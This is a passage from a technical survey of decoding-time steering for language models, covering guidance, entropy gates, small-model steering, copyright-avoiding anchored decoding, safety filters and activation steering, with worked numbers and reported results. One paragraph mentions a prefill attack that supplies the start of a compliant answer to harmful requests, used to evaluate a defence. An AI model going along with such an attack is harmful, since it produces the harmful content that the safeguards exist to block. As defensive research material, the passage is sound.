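log q(x) = log p₀(x) + w·(log p(x) − log p₀(x)),

after which the decoder renormalises. A strength w of 1 gives ordinary decoding, and a higher one overshoots the prompted prediction. Rearranging gives

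q(x) = p(x) · (p(x)/p₀(x))^(w−1) / Z.

Classifier-free guidance tilts the prompted distribution, using the log ratio ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) as the score and w − 1 as the strength. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(x)/p₀(x) is also the factor by which seeing the token multiplies the probability of the prompt, so guidance favours the tokens most characteristic of answers to that prompt.

### One step that changes and one that doesn't

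Suppose the prompt asks for an enthusiastic answer, and the model is about to write the first word. The numbers here are invented.

| Token | With the prompt | Without it | Ratio | After guidance at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| "Oh" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 0.55 |
| "In" | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

"Oh" moves from second place to first, with a KL divergence of 0.19 bits. Changing the temperature can't do this, because it keeps the tokens in the same order.

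Suppose the text so far ends in "Barack", and the runs with and without the prompt assign the same probability to every token, including 99% to "Obama". Every ratio is then 1, so guidance leaves the distribution unchanged at any strength. A slight difference between the runs has little effect. If "Obama" has 98.5% without the prompt and a single other token has the rest, guidance at 1.5 raises "Obama" from 99% to 99.2%.

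Guidance has little effect here because the two predictions agree, not because they are certain. It would have just as little effect at a high-entropy step if they agreed there.

### How an absurd token can win

Conversely, guidance can overturn the model's choice at a near-certain step. The first section's limit on a small push assumed a score between 0 and 1, but the score here is a log ratio, which has no upper limit. Suppose the model gives "yes" 99% and "no" 1% with the prompt, and "no" only 0.01% without it. The ratio for "no" is then 100, and guidance raises the probability of "no" to 9% at a strength of 1.5 and to just over 50% at a strength of 2. The variance of the score at this step is 0.21, about 21 times what a score of 0 or 1 would give.

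That shift might be what the operator wants, since the prompt did make "no" much more likely. The danger is with far less likely tokens, where the ratio compares two tiny probabilities that training did little to make accurate. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a related method that compares a large model with a small one. In a passage where "1961" was a correct next word, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small one gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The ratio is about 37,500, far higher than for any sensible word.

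Put the same two numbers into the guidance formula, and assume that the ratios of all other tokens are close to 1:

| Strength | Probability of "NetMessage" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 |
| 1.5 | 0.0000006 |
| 2 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.81 |

Li, Holtzman and colleagues prevent this with a plausibility threshold. The decoder discards every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the top token's. In guidance, the prompted prediction takes the large model's place. The threshold also acts as a crude entropy gate. Once the top token has more than 91% of the probability, the remaining tokens together have less than a tenth of that, so all of them are discarded and guidance cannot change the step.

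The threshold also alters ordinary sampling, because discarding unlikely tokens brings the output closer to greedy decoding even without amplification. A fair test therefore needs a third condition that applies only the threshold. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) includes one for models that describe images, but tests of guidance on text rarely include one.

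Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined guidance with this threshold to make models follow a system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. With a guidance strength of 1.5, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct followed precise instructions in 75.5% of cases, up from 66.6%, and kept to its task despite distractions in 78.2%, up from 63.3%. They then trained the same model further on realistic system prompts and on pairs of better and worse answers. The retrained model scored 84.0% and 81.3% without guidance, and guidance added only about a point to each. They report that the threshold itself contributed modest gains.

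### Guidance uses up entropy

In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance at 1.5 raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 73.6% to 81.3%, which beat the published score of a model with 540 billion parameters. Guidance doubles the computation, and it often did about as well as doubling the size of the model. But on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it lowered the score of every model they tried.

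They also tried replacing the empty prompt in the second run with a negative prompt. For a chatbot told to write a sad response, the second run used the default instructions, so guidance amplified only the difference between the two sets of instructions. At a strength of 3, human raters preferred the guided answer for following the instructions 75% of the time, and it was no less relevant to the user's question. In the table above, "NetMessage" would take over at that strength. The ratios were presumably small here because the two sets of instructions were nearly identical.

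Sanchez and colleagues ran Falcon-7B, a base model, on about 33,000 prompts with and without guidance. Guidance lowered the mean entropy from 5.4 to 4.7. Only about half of the tokens that made up the top 90% of the probability stayed the same, so guidance changed which tokens were likely as well as concentrating the probability.

The loss of entropy from guidance affects code generation. CodeGen-350M, a small code model, solved 11.0% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 22.0% with a hundred. Guidance at a strength of 1.1 raised the single-attempt rate to 11.8% but lowered the hundred-attempt rate to 20.1%. At a strength of 2, the rates fell to 8.6% and 17.6%. Some problems that the model had occasionally solved were no longer solved in a hundred attempts. Guidance works only when the model has some uncertainty about its output, and it reduces that uncertainty, which leaves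 less for a second intervention or further attempts to use.

Guidance can also raise entropy. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More to Solve More*, prove that, for any tilt, a small push lowers entropy if the score correlates positively with the tokens' existing log-probabilities and raises it if the correlation is negative. The tokens whose probability rises most when the prompt is added usually end up likely, so the correlation is usually positive. In the "yes" and "no" example it is negative, and guidance at a strength of 2 raises the entropy from 0.08 bits to 1 bit.

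### Guiding only the uncertain steps

Guidance never became standard for language models. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that systems that run large language models seldom include it. One reason is the extra compute needed for the second run. In *Less is More*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduce that compute with Minimal Test-Time Intervention, which uses an entropy gate like the one in SWEET, the code watermark. When the entropy exceeds the threshold, the decoder temporarily adds "OUTPUT ERROR" to the end of the text, has the model predict again, and applies guidance at a strength of 1.5 to move away from this second prediction.

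Ordinary guidance stores two sets of calculations, one for each version of the context. Here the second run reuses the first run's set and adds only two tokens. With Qwen3-14B, a full set of tests took 4,547 seconds without guidance, 12,411 with guidance at every step and 4,551 with the gate at 1.0.

The next table gives averages over six benchmarks covering knowledge, science, maths and code, all with greedy decoding. The thresholds are presumably in nats, so 0.5 would be about 0.7 bits.

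| Model | No guidance | Guidance at every step | Guidance above 0.5 | Share of tokens guided above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 21.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3 | 82.5 | 85.3 | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 31.2% |

For all five models, the gate outperforms applying guidance at every step, while applying it to a third of the tokens or fewer. Yang and colleagues also found that, with Qwen3-8B on code, guidance left the top token unchanged at the vast majority of steps, most of them low in entropy. The changes fell mainly on high-entropy steps. The formula predicts this for greedy decoding, because overturning a 99/1 split at a strength of 1.5 requires the runner-up's ratio to be more than 99², or about 9,800, times the top token's.

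A more direct test of the gate used AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard maths competition problems. Qwen3-8B attempted each problem eight times with ordinary random sampling.

| Where guidance applied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 73.75% |
| Everywhere | 73.34% |
| Only at steps with entropy of 1.5 or less | 71.67% |
| Only at steps with entropy above 1.5 | 78.34% |

About 2% of the tokens were above the threshold, and guiding those alone gave the best score. Yang and colleagues conclude that guidance at low-entropy steps is inherently harmful, because it introduces errors that build up over a long chain of reasoning.

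The numbers are too small to support so firm a conclusion. There were 240 attempts in each condition, so the loss from guiding low-entropy steps was five answers and the gain from guiding high-entropy steps was eleven. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is up to 4 points. The threshold of 1.5 nats was also the best of five for this model. It is high enough that a step with four equally likely tokens, which has an entropy of 1.39 nats, would count as low-entropy, so the experiment shows little about steps where the model is nearly certain.

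With the threshold at 1.0, gated guidance scored 2 to 15 points higher on AIME than guidance applied at every step, across all five models. For Qwen3-32B, guiding every step lowered the score from 79.6% to 72.9%, while gated guidance raised it to 82.9%. Part of this gap may come from how the two methods make the second prediction, because ordinary guidance replaces the question with the negative prompt, while the gated method keeps the question and adds the negative prompt at the end.

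### Other explanations for the gains

In the Qwen3 family, the average gain over plain decoding shrinks as model size increases, from 3.4 points to 3.0 to 0.9. The share of tokens above the threshold is almost the same for all three models, so the smaller gain doesn't seem to come from larger models being more certain.

Scores near the ceiling explain the trend better. On HumanEval, scores without guidance rise from 87.2% for the smallest of the three models to 97.6% for the largest, while the gain from guidance falls from 7.9 points to 0.6. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, no Qwen3 model exceeds 62% without guidance, and the gains are 3.5, 6.6 and 4.0 points, with no downward trend.

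The large gain for DeepSeek-R1-7B has another cause. Under greedy decoding, this model often repeated itself and scored only 29.3% on GPQA-Diamond. The gate raised that to 51.5%, which accounts for about a third of the model's average gain of 9.3 points. Anything that broke the loops, including ordinary random sampling, might have done the same. In tests on this model, Yang and colleagues found that "OUTPUT ERROR" worked best as a general-purpose negative prompt, but "OUTPUT CORRECT" and even "apple" also beat plain greedy decoding. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from disturbing the greedy path at uncertain points, whatever the direction. Breaking repetition can't explain all of the gains, because those on AIME appeared under random sampling.

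An outside test gave mixed results. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) applied the method to two models that pass each token through the same layers many times. The method helped the weaker model slightly on most tasks. On Ouro-1.4B, it lowered the GSM8K score from 78.7% to 76.9% and raised the MATH-500 score from 50.2% to 54.2%. When the answer also had to be in the required form, the method lowered the MATH-500 score from 34.6% to 22.6%.

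Yu, So and Park's own method steers away from the model's prediction at an earlier pass. On GSM8K, applying it only to the 11% of tokens whose predictions were unstable, which usually had high entropy, gained 2.5 points. Applying it to the other 89% gained 1.4, and applying it to all tokens gained 3.2. Intervening at the easier steps therefore helped a little instead of doing harm, possibly because the method uses a plausibility threshold, which Minimal Test-Time Intervention lacks. If the threshold already protects the near-certain steps, a separate rule for skipping them adds less benefit.

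### When the outcome is already settled

Guidance can improve the result of a step only if the model is uncertain which token to choose and some of the available tokens lead to better results than others. Experiments with masked diffusion models separate these two conditions. These models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order, so they can determine the gist of a text while most of the words are still missing.

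*Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) examines the chance that a model completing a partial text without guidance will meet the user's requirement. It proves that a small amount of guidance at one step changes this chance in proportion to the covariance between the log ratio and the chance of success after each possible next step. The variance rule of the first section is the special case in which the score is itself what the operator wants. If the covariance is negative, guidance makes success less likely. The covariance is zero when every available next step leaves the same chance of success, however uncertain the words may be.

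In one experiment, researchers tested LLaDA-Instruct on 13 tasks with 200 prompts each, such as using certain words or writing to a given length. For each prompt, they looked for the earliest point at which they could switch guidance off without a meaningful loss. Stopping there kept the success rate within 3 percentage points of full guidance on every task. At the median stopping point, 70% of the text was still blank on the keyword tasks, 78% on the length task and 55% on the sentiment task. Guidance added almost nothing after that point, even though much of the wording was still undecided.

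In every task, some prompts succeeded without guidance, some needed it, some failed either way and some did worse with it. For a minority of prompts in most tasks, Zhou and colleagues found no point in the first 60% of the steps where guidance could safely stop. On the sentiment task, stopping guidance early raised the success rate from 66.6% to 70.8%, so guidance in the later steps had been lowering it.

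## Steering a model's logits with a second model

Classifier-free guidance takes both of its predictions from the same model, but other methods take the score from a second model, which can be much smaller than the one it steers. These methods also apply a tilt, adding w·s(x) to the main model's logit for each token x, where s(x) is the second model's score and w is the strength.

If the second model is a classifier, the score for a candidate token x is log P(c | text so far, x), the log-probability that the text with x added has an attribute c, such as a positive tone. By Bayes' rule, adding this score to the logits at a strength of 1 gives the next-token distribution conditioned on the attribute. The method is slow because the classifier has to run on the text again for every candidate token.

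A pair of small language models scores the whole vocabulary at once. One model, the expert, has learned the wanted behaviour and the other has not. The score is the expert's logits minus the other model's. *DExperts* (2021) used such pairs to reduce toxic language and control sentiment, but took two to three times as long as ordinary decoding. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) used the same arithmetic to imitate post-training. It subtracts the logits of a small untuned model from those of its chat version, then adds the difference to the logits of a large untuned model. This approximates a tuned large model without changing the large model's weights.

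The three models must share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes. It steered Llama-3.1-8B with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 models, and the combination consistently beat both the unsteered Llama and the small tuned model.

### One token from a small pair

Suppose a large untuned model is about to write the first word of its answer to a maths question. The numbers are invented.

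| Token | Large model | Small untuned model | Small tuned model | Ratio of tuned to untuned | Result at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| "To" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.76 |

The tilt gives "To" a weight of 0.20 × 6 = 1.2 out of a total of 1.58, so its probability is 0.76. The large model now probably begins "To solve this" and works through the problem instead of immediately giving a number. The KL divergence is 1.1 bits.

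A few words later the text reads "39 + 4 =". The large model gives "43" a probability of 99.9% and "42" 0.1%. The small models are worse at arithmetic, and tuning happened to lower their probability for "43" from 70% to 60% and raise it for "42" from 20% to 30%. The tilt raises the large model's probability for "42" only from 0.1% to 0.17%. Steering has little effect when the large model is nearly certain, which makes code hard to watermark but here protects the large model's arithmetic from the small models' mistakes. As with guidance, the protection isn't absolute.

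### Where tuned and untuned models disagree

If steering mostly matters at uncertain steps, a decoder could skip it at the others. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) tested this by having tuned models answer questions and checking, at each position, what the untuned version of the same model would have written. For Llama-2-70B and its chat version on GSM8K, the two models' top tokens differed more than 90% of the time where the untuned model's top probability was below 0.1.

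Some of this is expected whatever the tuning did, because a model whose top token has a probability below 10% usually has a close runner-up, and almost any change to the logits will swap the two. Fei and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which counts a position as alignment-related only if the tuned model's top token ranks below third in the untuned model's distribution. Over 80% of these positions had a top probability below 0.5, compared with only 11% of all positions.

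In their method, the large untuned model generates text until its top probability drops below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A small tuned model then supplies one word, and the large model continues. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks.

| Models (large, small) | Large untuned | Small tuned | Large tuned | Large untuned with nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
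| Gemma-2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

The small model usually supplied about a tenth of the final tokens, mostly formatting and transition words such as "Great" or "Here". On a smaller sample, nudging scored 5 to 10 points higher than proxy-tuning, although Fei and colleagues ran proxy-tuning with only the 100 most likely tokens from each model.

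The content of the inserted words clearly matters here. The previous section left this open, because even "apple" worked as a negative prompt, so perhaps any disturbance at an uncertain step would help. Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% of the GSM8K problems alone, 43.3% with words from OLMo's 7B tuned model, 65.3% with words from Llama-2-7B-chat, and 74.6% with words from the 2B model in its own family.

Nudging replaces the token regardless of the probability the large model gives the new one, so it isn't a tilt. Each replacement changes the large model's distribution as much as a mask that allows only the new token. The threshold therefore also prevents replacements at near-certain steps, where any replacement would be a large change.

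Later work supports the link between uncertainty and disagreement. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) ranked token positions by how strongly two models disagreed and, separately, by the base model's entropy, and found a strong overlap between the top positions in the two rankings. The shared positions often held words used to plan the next step of a solution. *AdaDec* (2025) compared code models with reference programs instead of a second model. Across 130,000 to 180,000 tokens per model, the correct token tended to rank lower in the model's distribution when entropy was higher.

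*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea without a tuned helper model. When entropy exceeds a threshold, the decoder uses the gradient of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) to choose a token, rewrites the following segment several times and keeps the version with the highest reward. Lin and Zhang tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 harmful requests, using an attack that supplies the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

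| Entropy threshold | Tokens inserted | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 13.8% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 9.7% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 6.3% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 3.1% | 38% |

Without intervention, 54% of attacks on the full set of requests succeeded. Intervening only at the most uncertain tenth of positions worked about as well as intervening more often.

Lin and Zhang also report that entropy is a better trigger than the top probability used by Fei and colleagues, with 26% of attacks succeeding rather than 32%. That comparison is fair only if both triggers fire equally often. The table shows that a somewhat lower firing rate could alone produce a gap this large.

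### How hard to push a confident model

In *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, Deng, Kung and Peng (2025) present DECO-G, a method that steers a model towards a format while giving it only the task. A separate module estimates, for each candidate token, the probability that the finished text will satisfy the format. The decoder then multiplies the model's probabilities by these estimates raised to a power γ. This approximates the ideal correction for grammar constraints, which also weights each token by its chance of leading to a valid ending. The module is a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model, which Deng and colleagues fitted to over a million of the main model's own responses.

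On GSM8K, solutions had to contain the phrase "The final answer is", and every output did. Compared with an ordinary prompt, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 83.6% to 88.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 90.5% to 91.7% on Qwen3-8B. The Llama result used γ = 1. Both Qwen models needed γ = 2 because the score was too weak at γ = 1 to steer them away from their default outputs.

Deng and colleagues suspected that Qwen's distributions were more peaked. They measured the average entropy per step in 100 GSM8K responses and found it significantly higher for Llama than for either Qwen model. (They suggest heavier fine-tuning as the cause, a subject for the section on post-training.)

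A hundred worked solutions contain thousands of next-token distributions, enough to establish that the averages differ on this task. They are much weaker evidence that entropy sets the required strength, because they come from only three models, two of them from the same family. Each Llama or Qwen model also has a format module fitted to its own output, and these modules may differ in accuracy. Finally, an average over whole solutions is a poor guide to the few steps where the answer phrase could begin.

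The mechanism is still plausible. Deng and colleagues used greedy decoding, where doubling all of a model's logits has exactly the same effect on its choices as halving the strength of the score. If the leads of Qwen's top tokens are about twice as large as Llama's where the phrase could start, then γ = 2 compensates for the difference. Measuring those leads would test the explanation more directly than average entropy does.

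### Two entropy rules that seem to conflict

DECO-G uses one steering strength per model. Other methods change the strength from step to step, and two of them appear to do so in opposite directions.

*Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAIF sampling, which steers a language model with an ordinary text classifier. To save time, the classifier scores only the 100 most likely candidates for the next token. To reduce toxicity, the decoder multiplies each candidate's probability by its estimated toxicity raised to the power −5. A candidate rated 1% toxic therefore gains a factor of 100,000 over one rated 10%, which is enough to overturn the language model's choice even when it gives one token a probability of 99.9%. Raising the probability of being non-toxic to the power 5 would give a factor of only 1.6, but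 Sitdikov and colleagues found that the negative power removed more toxicity and left the text more fluent.

GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Without steering, 43.1% of prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. DExperts lowered this to 6.4% under the same kind of sampling, and CAIF to 3.3%. For the most toxic prompts, DExperts produced fewer toxic texts than CAIF but greatly reduced fluency.

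CAIF can also steer only at steps where the entropy exceeds a threshold, on the reasoning that low-entropy tokens contribute little to the meaning. With a threshold of 3.2 it steers about half of the steps, and with 5.0 about a fifth. This reduced toxicity almost as well as steering at every step. On sentiment it did as well or better, though it needed stronger steering for neutral prompts. But it was only marginally better than steering the same share of steps at fixed intervals, so the choice of steps mattered little in this experiment.

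ECO decoding, from Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, steers the emotion or purpose of chatbot replies. It seems to reverse CAIF's rule because its weights fall as entropy rises:

q(x) ∝ p(x)^a · P(c | text so far, x)^(λb), where a = 1 + 1/(1 + H₁) and b = 1 + 1/(1 + H₂).

H₁ is the entropy of the language model's distribution over its top candidates, and H₂ measures how evenly the classifier's scores are spread over the same candidates. When the language model is certain, a is 2, which doubles that model's weight. When it is very uncertain, a approaches 1. With b fixed, the classifier therefore has up to twice as much relative influence at an uncertain step as at a certain one. ECO reduces the classifier's influence when the language model's entropy is low, whereas CAIF switches the classifier off below an entropy threshold.

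Some of Shin and colleagues' wording contradicts their formula. In one place they say it gives higher weights to distributions with higher entropy, and in an appendix they recommend stronger control at low entropy. The formulas in that appendix contain the classifier's entropy, so the recommendation makes sense for H₂ but not for H₁.

Their experiments confirm this reading. With a weight based only on the model's entropy, the share of replies with the right emotion fell from 80.5% to 79.2% and grammar improved very slightly, as expected from strengthening the model. A weight based on the classifier's entropy raised the share to 81.2%. The classifier's entropy is low when a few candidates fit the attribute much better than the others, which roughly means that the score has a high variance. ECO's gain therefore seems to come from steering more strongly where the score separates the tokens.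 The size of the gain depends on both the data and the model. For emotion in everyday conversations, at matched grammar scores, it was 2.9 points on a model with 176 million parameters and 0.2 points on Llama-2-7B. On MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues about services such as hotels and trains, it was 1.3 points on the smaller model and 2.7 points on Llama-2-7B.

### A divergence budget measured from a safe model

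An entropy gate, which intervenes only when the model's output entropy is high, fails when the model reproduces a book from its training data. The model gives each word a probability close to 1, so the gate would skip the steps that need intervention.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, handle this case with two models. The safe one has seen only public-domain and openly licensed text and writes poorly. The risky one writes well but may reproduce copyrighted passages. At each step, the decoder looks for the distribution closest to the risky model's, among those whose KL divergence from the safe model's is within a limit. The solution is a weighted geometric mean,

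q(x) = p_safe(x)^(1−v) · p_risky(x)^v / Z,

with v between 0 and 1, as large as the limit allows. This is the guidance formula with the safe model in place of the unprompted run, except that guidance overshoots the better prediction and anchored decoding stops at or before it.

The budget is a limit on KL divergence from the safe model. The user chooses an average of k nats per token, which gives a total of K = kT for texts of up to T tokens. Because KL divergence adds up over positions, limiting it at every step guarantees that the distribution of whole texts stays within K nats of the safe model's for every prompt.

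Suppose the risky model assigns a probability of 99% to the next word of a novel and the safe model assigns it 1%. Matching the risky model exactly requires a divergence of 4.5 nats from the safe model. If the limit is 1 nat, the word's probability is 36%. If the same probabilities and limit apply to each of ten words in a row, the chance of copying all ten falls from 90% under the risky model to about 0.003%.

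The formal guarantee is looser than this, because it limits an average over all the texts the decoder might write. If each of the first 50 tokens of a passage has a probability of 1% under the safe model, and the allowance is 1 nat per token, a standard inequality shows only that the decoder copies all 50 at most 22% of the time. At 5 nats per token, the inequality gives no limit. He et al. also derive a version that bounds the worst case instead of the average. It gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

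A fixed allowance at every step would waste most of the budget, since the two models usually agree. The allowance at step t is therefore

k_t = max(0, t·k − amount already spent − debt).

With k = 1, nine steps that use 0.1 nats each leave 9.1 nats for the tenth. The debt is the average of the five largest log ratios of the risky model's probability to the safe model's across the prompt's tokens, so the opening of a famous novel produces a large debt. With k = 1 and a debt of 4 nats, the safe model alone generates the first four tokens.

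Saving allowance is risky because 9.1 nats would be enough for two memorised words at full strength. In the experiments, the saving rule still gave a better trade-off between copying and quality than a fixed cap or a single lump sum. This may be partly because copying mostly starts near the beginning of a text, before the decoder has saved much. Removing the debt made the trade-off worse.

He and colleagues tested six pairs of models on passages from 16 copyrighted novels and on prompts for biographies. They looked for settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and the safe model. At those settings, anchored decoding with Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, and 53% of its factual claims were correct. The best competing method scored 3.77 and 44%, and the safe model alone scored 3.0 and 9%.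 Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the risky model alone.

The divergence between the two models also served as a warning sign, since it was larger on prompts from the novels than on prompts for new stories or biographies, with the biggest difference among the extreme values. Disagreement between models may also be a better signal than entropy in reasoning. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 on MATH500 and 0.85 on GSM8K, compared with 0.72 and 0.82 for entropy.

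### Limiting unnecessary interventions

Most answers would be harmless without a safety filter, and changing one of those risks making it less helpful without making it safer. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) bounds how often a filter changes answers that would have been harmless anyway.

Einbinder and colleagues score each candidate token by its value V, the probability that the finished response will be safe if the unmodified model continues from there. They mask every token whose value is below a threshold c, so how much each step changes the model's distribution depends on the feasible mass, the total probability the model gave to the tokens that remain. A tilt would instead multiply each token's probability by e^(λV), which changes the distribution at every step where the candidates differ in value.

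Let p be the probability that the unmodified model answers a given prompt safely. Among responses that would have ended safely, the share that the filter ever touches is at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p,

averaged over prompts. If p is 0.9 and c is 0.3, that is 4.8%. The proof follows the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, as the text grows. They start at (1 − p)/p. Among responses that end safely, their expected value stays the same from each token to the next, and a non-negative quantity with this property rarely climbs far above its start. The filter acts only if the odds exceed (1 − c)/c, and the chance of that is at most the starting odds divided by this level.

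The theorem requires the true value, which is unknown. In practice, a small network estimates it from the model's hidden states. Einbinder and colleagues use a separate set of safe responses to choose c so that the filter alters at most a target share of safe responses. The measured share was close to the target. At similar levels of safety, the filtered responses also stayed closer to the original model's responses than those of competing methods did.

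However, the guarantee doesn't make the intervention rare. The next table gives the percentage of harmless responses in a test of how well the method tolerates errors in the value, before any artificial error is added.

| Prompts | No steering | Tilt | Filter | Safe responses the filter may alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 79.5 | 93.5 | 85% |
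| BeaverTails | 86 | 88.5 | 92.5 | 65% |

The filter did best on all three sets, but it was allowed to alter about half or more of the responses that needed no change. Einbinder and colleagues ran the tilt at the weakest of the five strengths in the main experiments to make the two methods comparable. The model that judged harmlessness had also labelled the training data for the value estimate, so the scores may be too high for every method that uses this estimate.

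Low entropy limits the filter as well. The decoder draws a batch of candidates from the model rather than computing the mask over the whole vocabulary. It accepts the first candidate above the threshold, or the one with the highest value if none passes. If the model puts 99.9% on a single unsafe token, ten draws contain an alternative only 1% of the time, so the decoder usually has to write the unsafe token.

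## Steering hidden states instead of logits

Steering with a second model changes the next-token distribution after the main model has produced it. Activation steering acts earlier, while the model is still computing that distribution. If low entropy limits steering only because little probability is left to move at the end, an earlier edit might avoid the limit.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and the final state determines the logits. The usual way to steer has four steps:

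1. Run the model on texts that show a trait, such as joy, and record the hidden states at one layer.
2. Do the same with texts that lack the trait or show its opposite.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector v.
4. During generation, add α·v to the hidden state at that layer, where α is the strength.

An early paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), steered a model towards the topic of weddings and compared its predictions with the unsteered model's on about 500,000 tokens of web text. The tokens whose probability rose most were mostly words related to weddings.

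### The last layer and the earlier ones

At the last layer, each token x has a fixed vector w(x), and its logit is the dot product of w(x) with the hidden state (leaving aside a normalisation step). Adding α·v to the hidden state therefore changes the logit by α·w(x)·v, which depends on the token but not on the context. Steering the last layer is a tilt with one fixed score per token, so the arithmetic of the first section applies.

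An edit at an earlier layer also changes what the remaining layers compute. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final state as h + α·v + R(α), where R(α) is the combined effect of those changes. Since R(α) depends on the text so far, the same vector can favour different tokens in different contexts.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.01%. Replacing France with Italy in the model's hidden states might raise that to 99%. A logit bias would have to add 13.8 to "Rome" to have the same effect, while watermarks typically add only 1 to 3. If the next question is about the country's language, the hidden-state edit would make "Italian" more likely, but the logit bias would still favour "Rome".

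The KL divergence is about 13 bits by either route. The first section's limit still applies, so at a single step activation steering can't achieve more than a tilt with the same KL divergence. Its practical advantage is that one vector can produce large changes that suit the context.

Editing a hidden state can also alter later predictions without changing the current token, because the edited state stays in the model's cache, where later positions can attend to it. A change to the logits affects later text only if it changes the chosen token. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, a small logit bias would therefore have no effect, but a hidden-state edit might still change later tokens. None of the experiments below measures this delayed effect separately.

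### How behaviour responds to strength

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering as a change in how strongly a model believes that it should behave in some way. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, and measured how often its answer matched a persona such as a narcissist. Before the question, the prompt contained up to 128 answered examples in keeping with the persona. If P is the probability of a matching answer and N the number of examples, their model is

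ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + a·α + g·N^k, with k below 1.

The constant b describes the unsteered model, a describes how strongly the model responds to the vector, and g describes how strongly it responds to the examples. Steering and examples both add to the log-odds, so P follows an S-shaped curve as the steering strength grows. Predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 on strengths left out of the fitting.

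The experiment also gives indirect evidence that the vector's effect depends on context. "Yes" matches the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a fixed bias towards "Yes" would raise the match on one half and lower it on the other. If both halves start out alike, such a bias can't change the number of examples at which the average match reaches 50%. Steering did change that number, and the model predicted the crossing points with a correlation of 0.97.

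For an output that starts near certainty, the formula gives the same result as a logit bias on a favoured list, so a given push changes P much less when P starts at 1% than at 50%. The slope of the curve is a·P(1 − P), so the variance rule applies to behaviours as well as tokens. A few examples in the prompt can move P onto the steep part of the curve, where the same vector has a much larger effect.

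However, Bigelow and colleagues fitted their curve to averages over many statements. An average of 50% can consist of answers that are each nearly certain, half one way and half the other, so the curve doesn't directly show how a single near-certain answer responds to steering. The curve also holds only for moderate steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

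Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a similar curve from a simplified model with a single hidden layer and perfect training. In this model, a token's score is its average log-probability after the positive examples minus its average after the negative ones. This score is the log ratio from classifier-free guidance, averaged over examples. The next table applies the curve to three words with invented probabilities and scores.

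| Strength | "fine" (score 0) | "sad" (score 2) | "despair" (score 3) | Both sad words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.093 | 0.084 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.215 | 0.529 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.127 | 0.852 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.052 | 0.947 | 1.00 |

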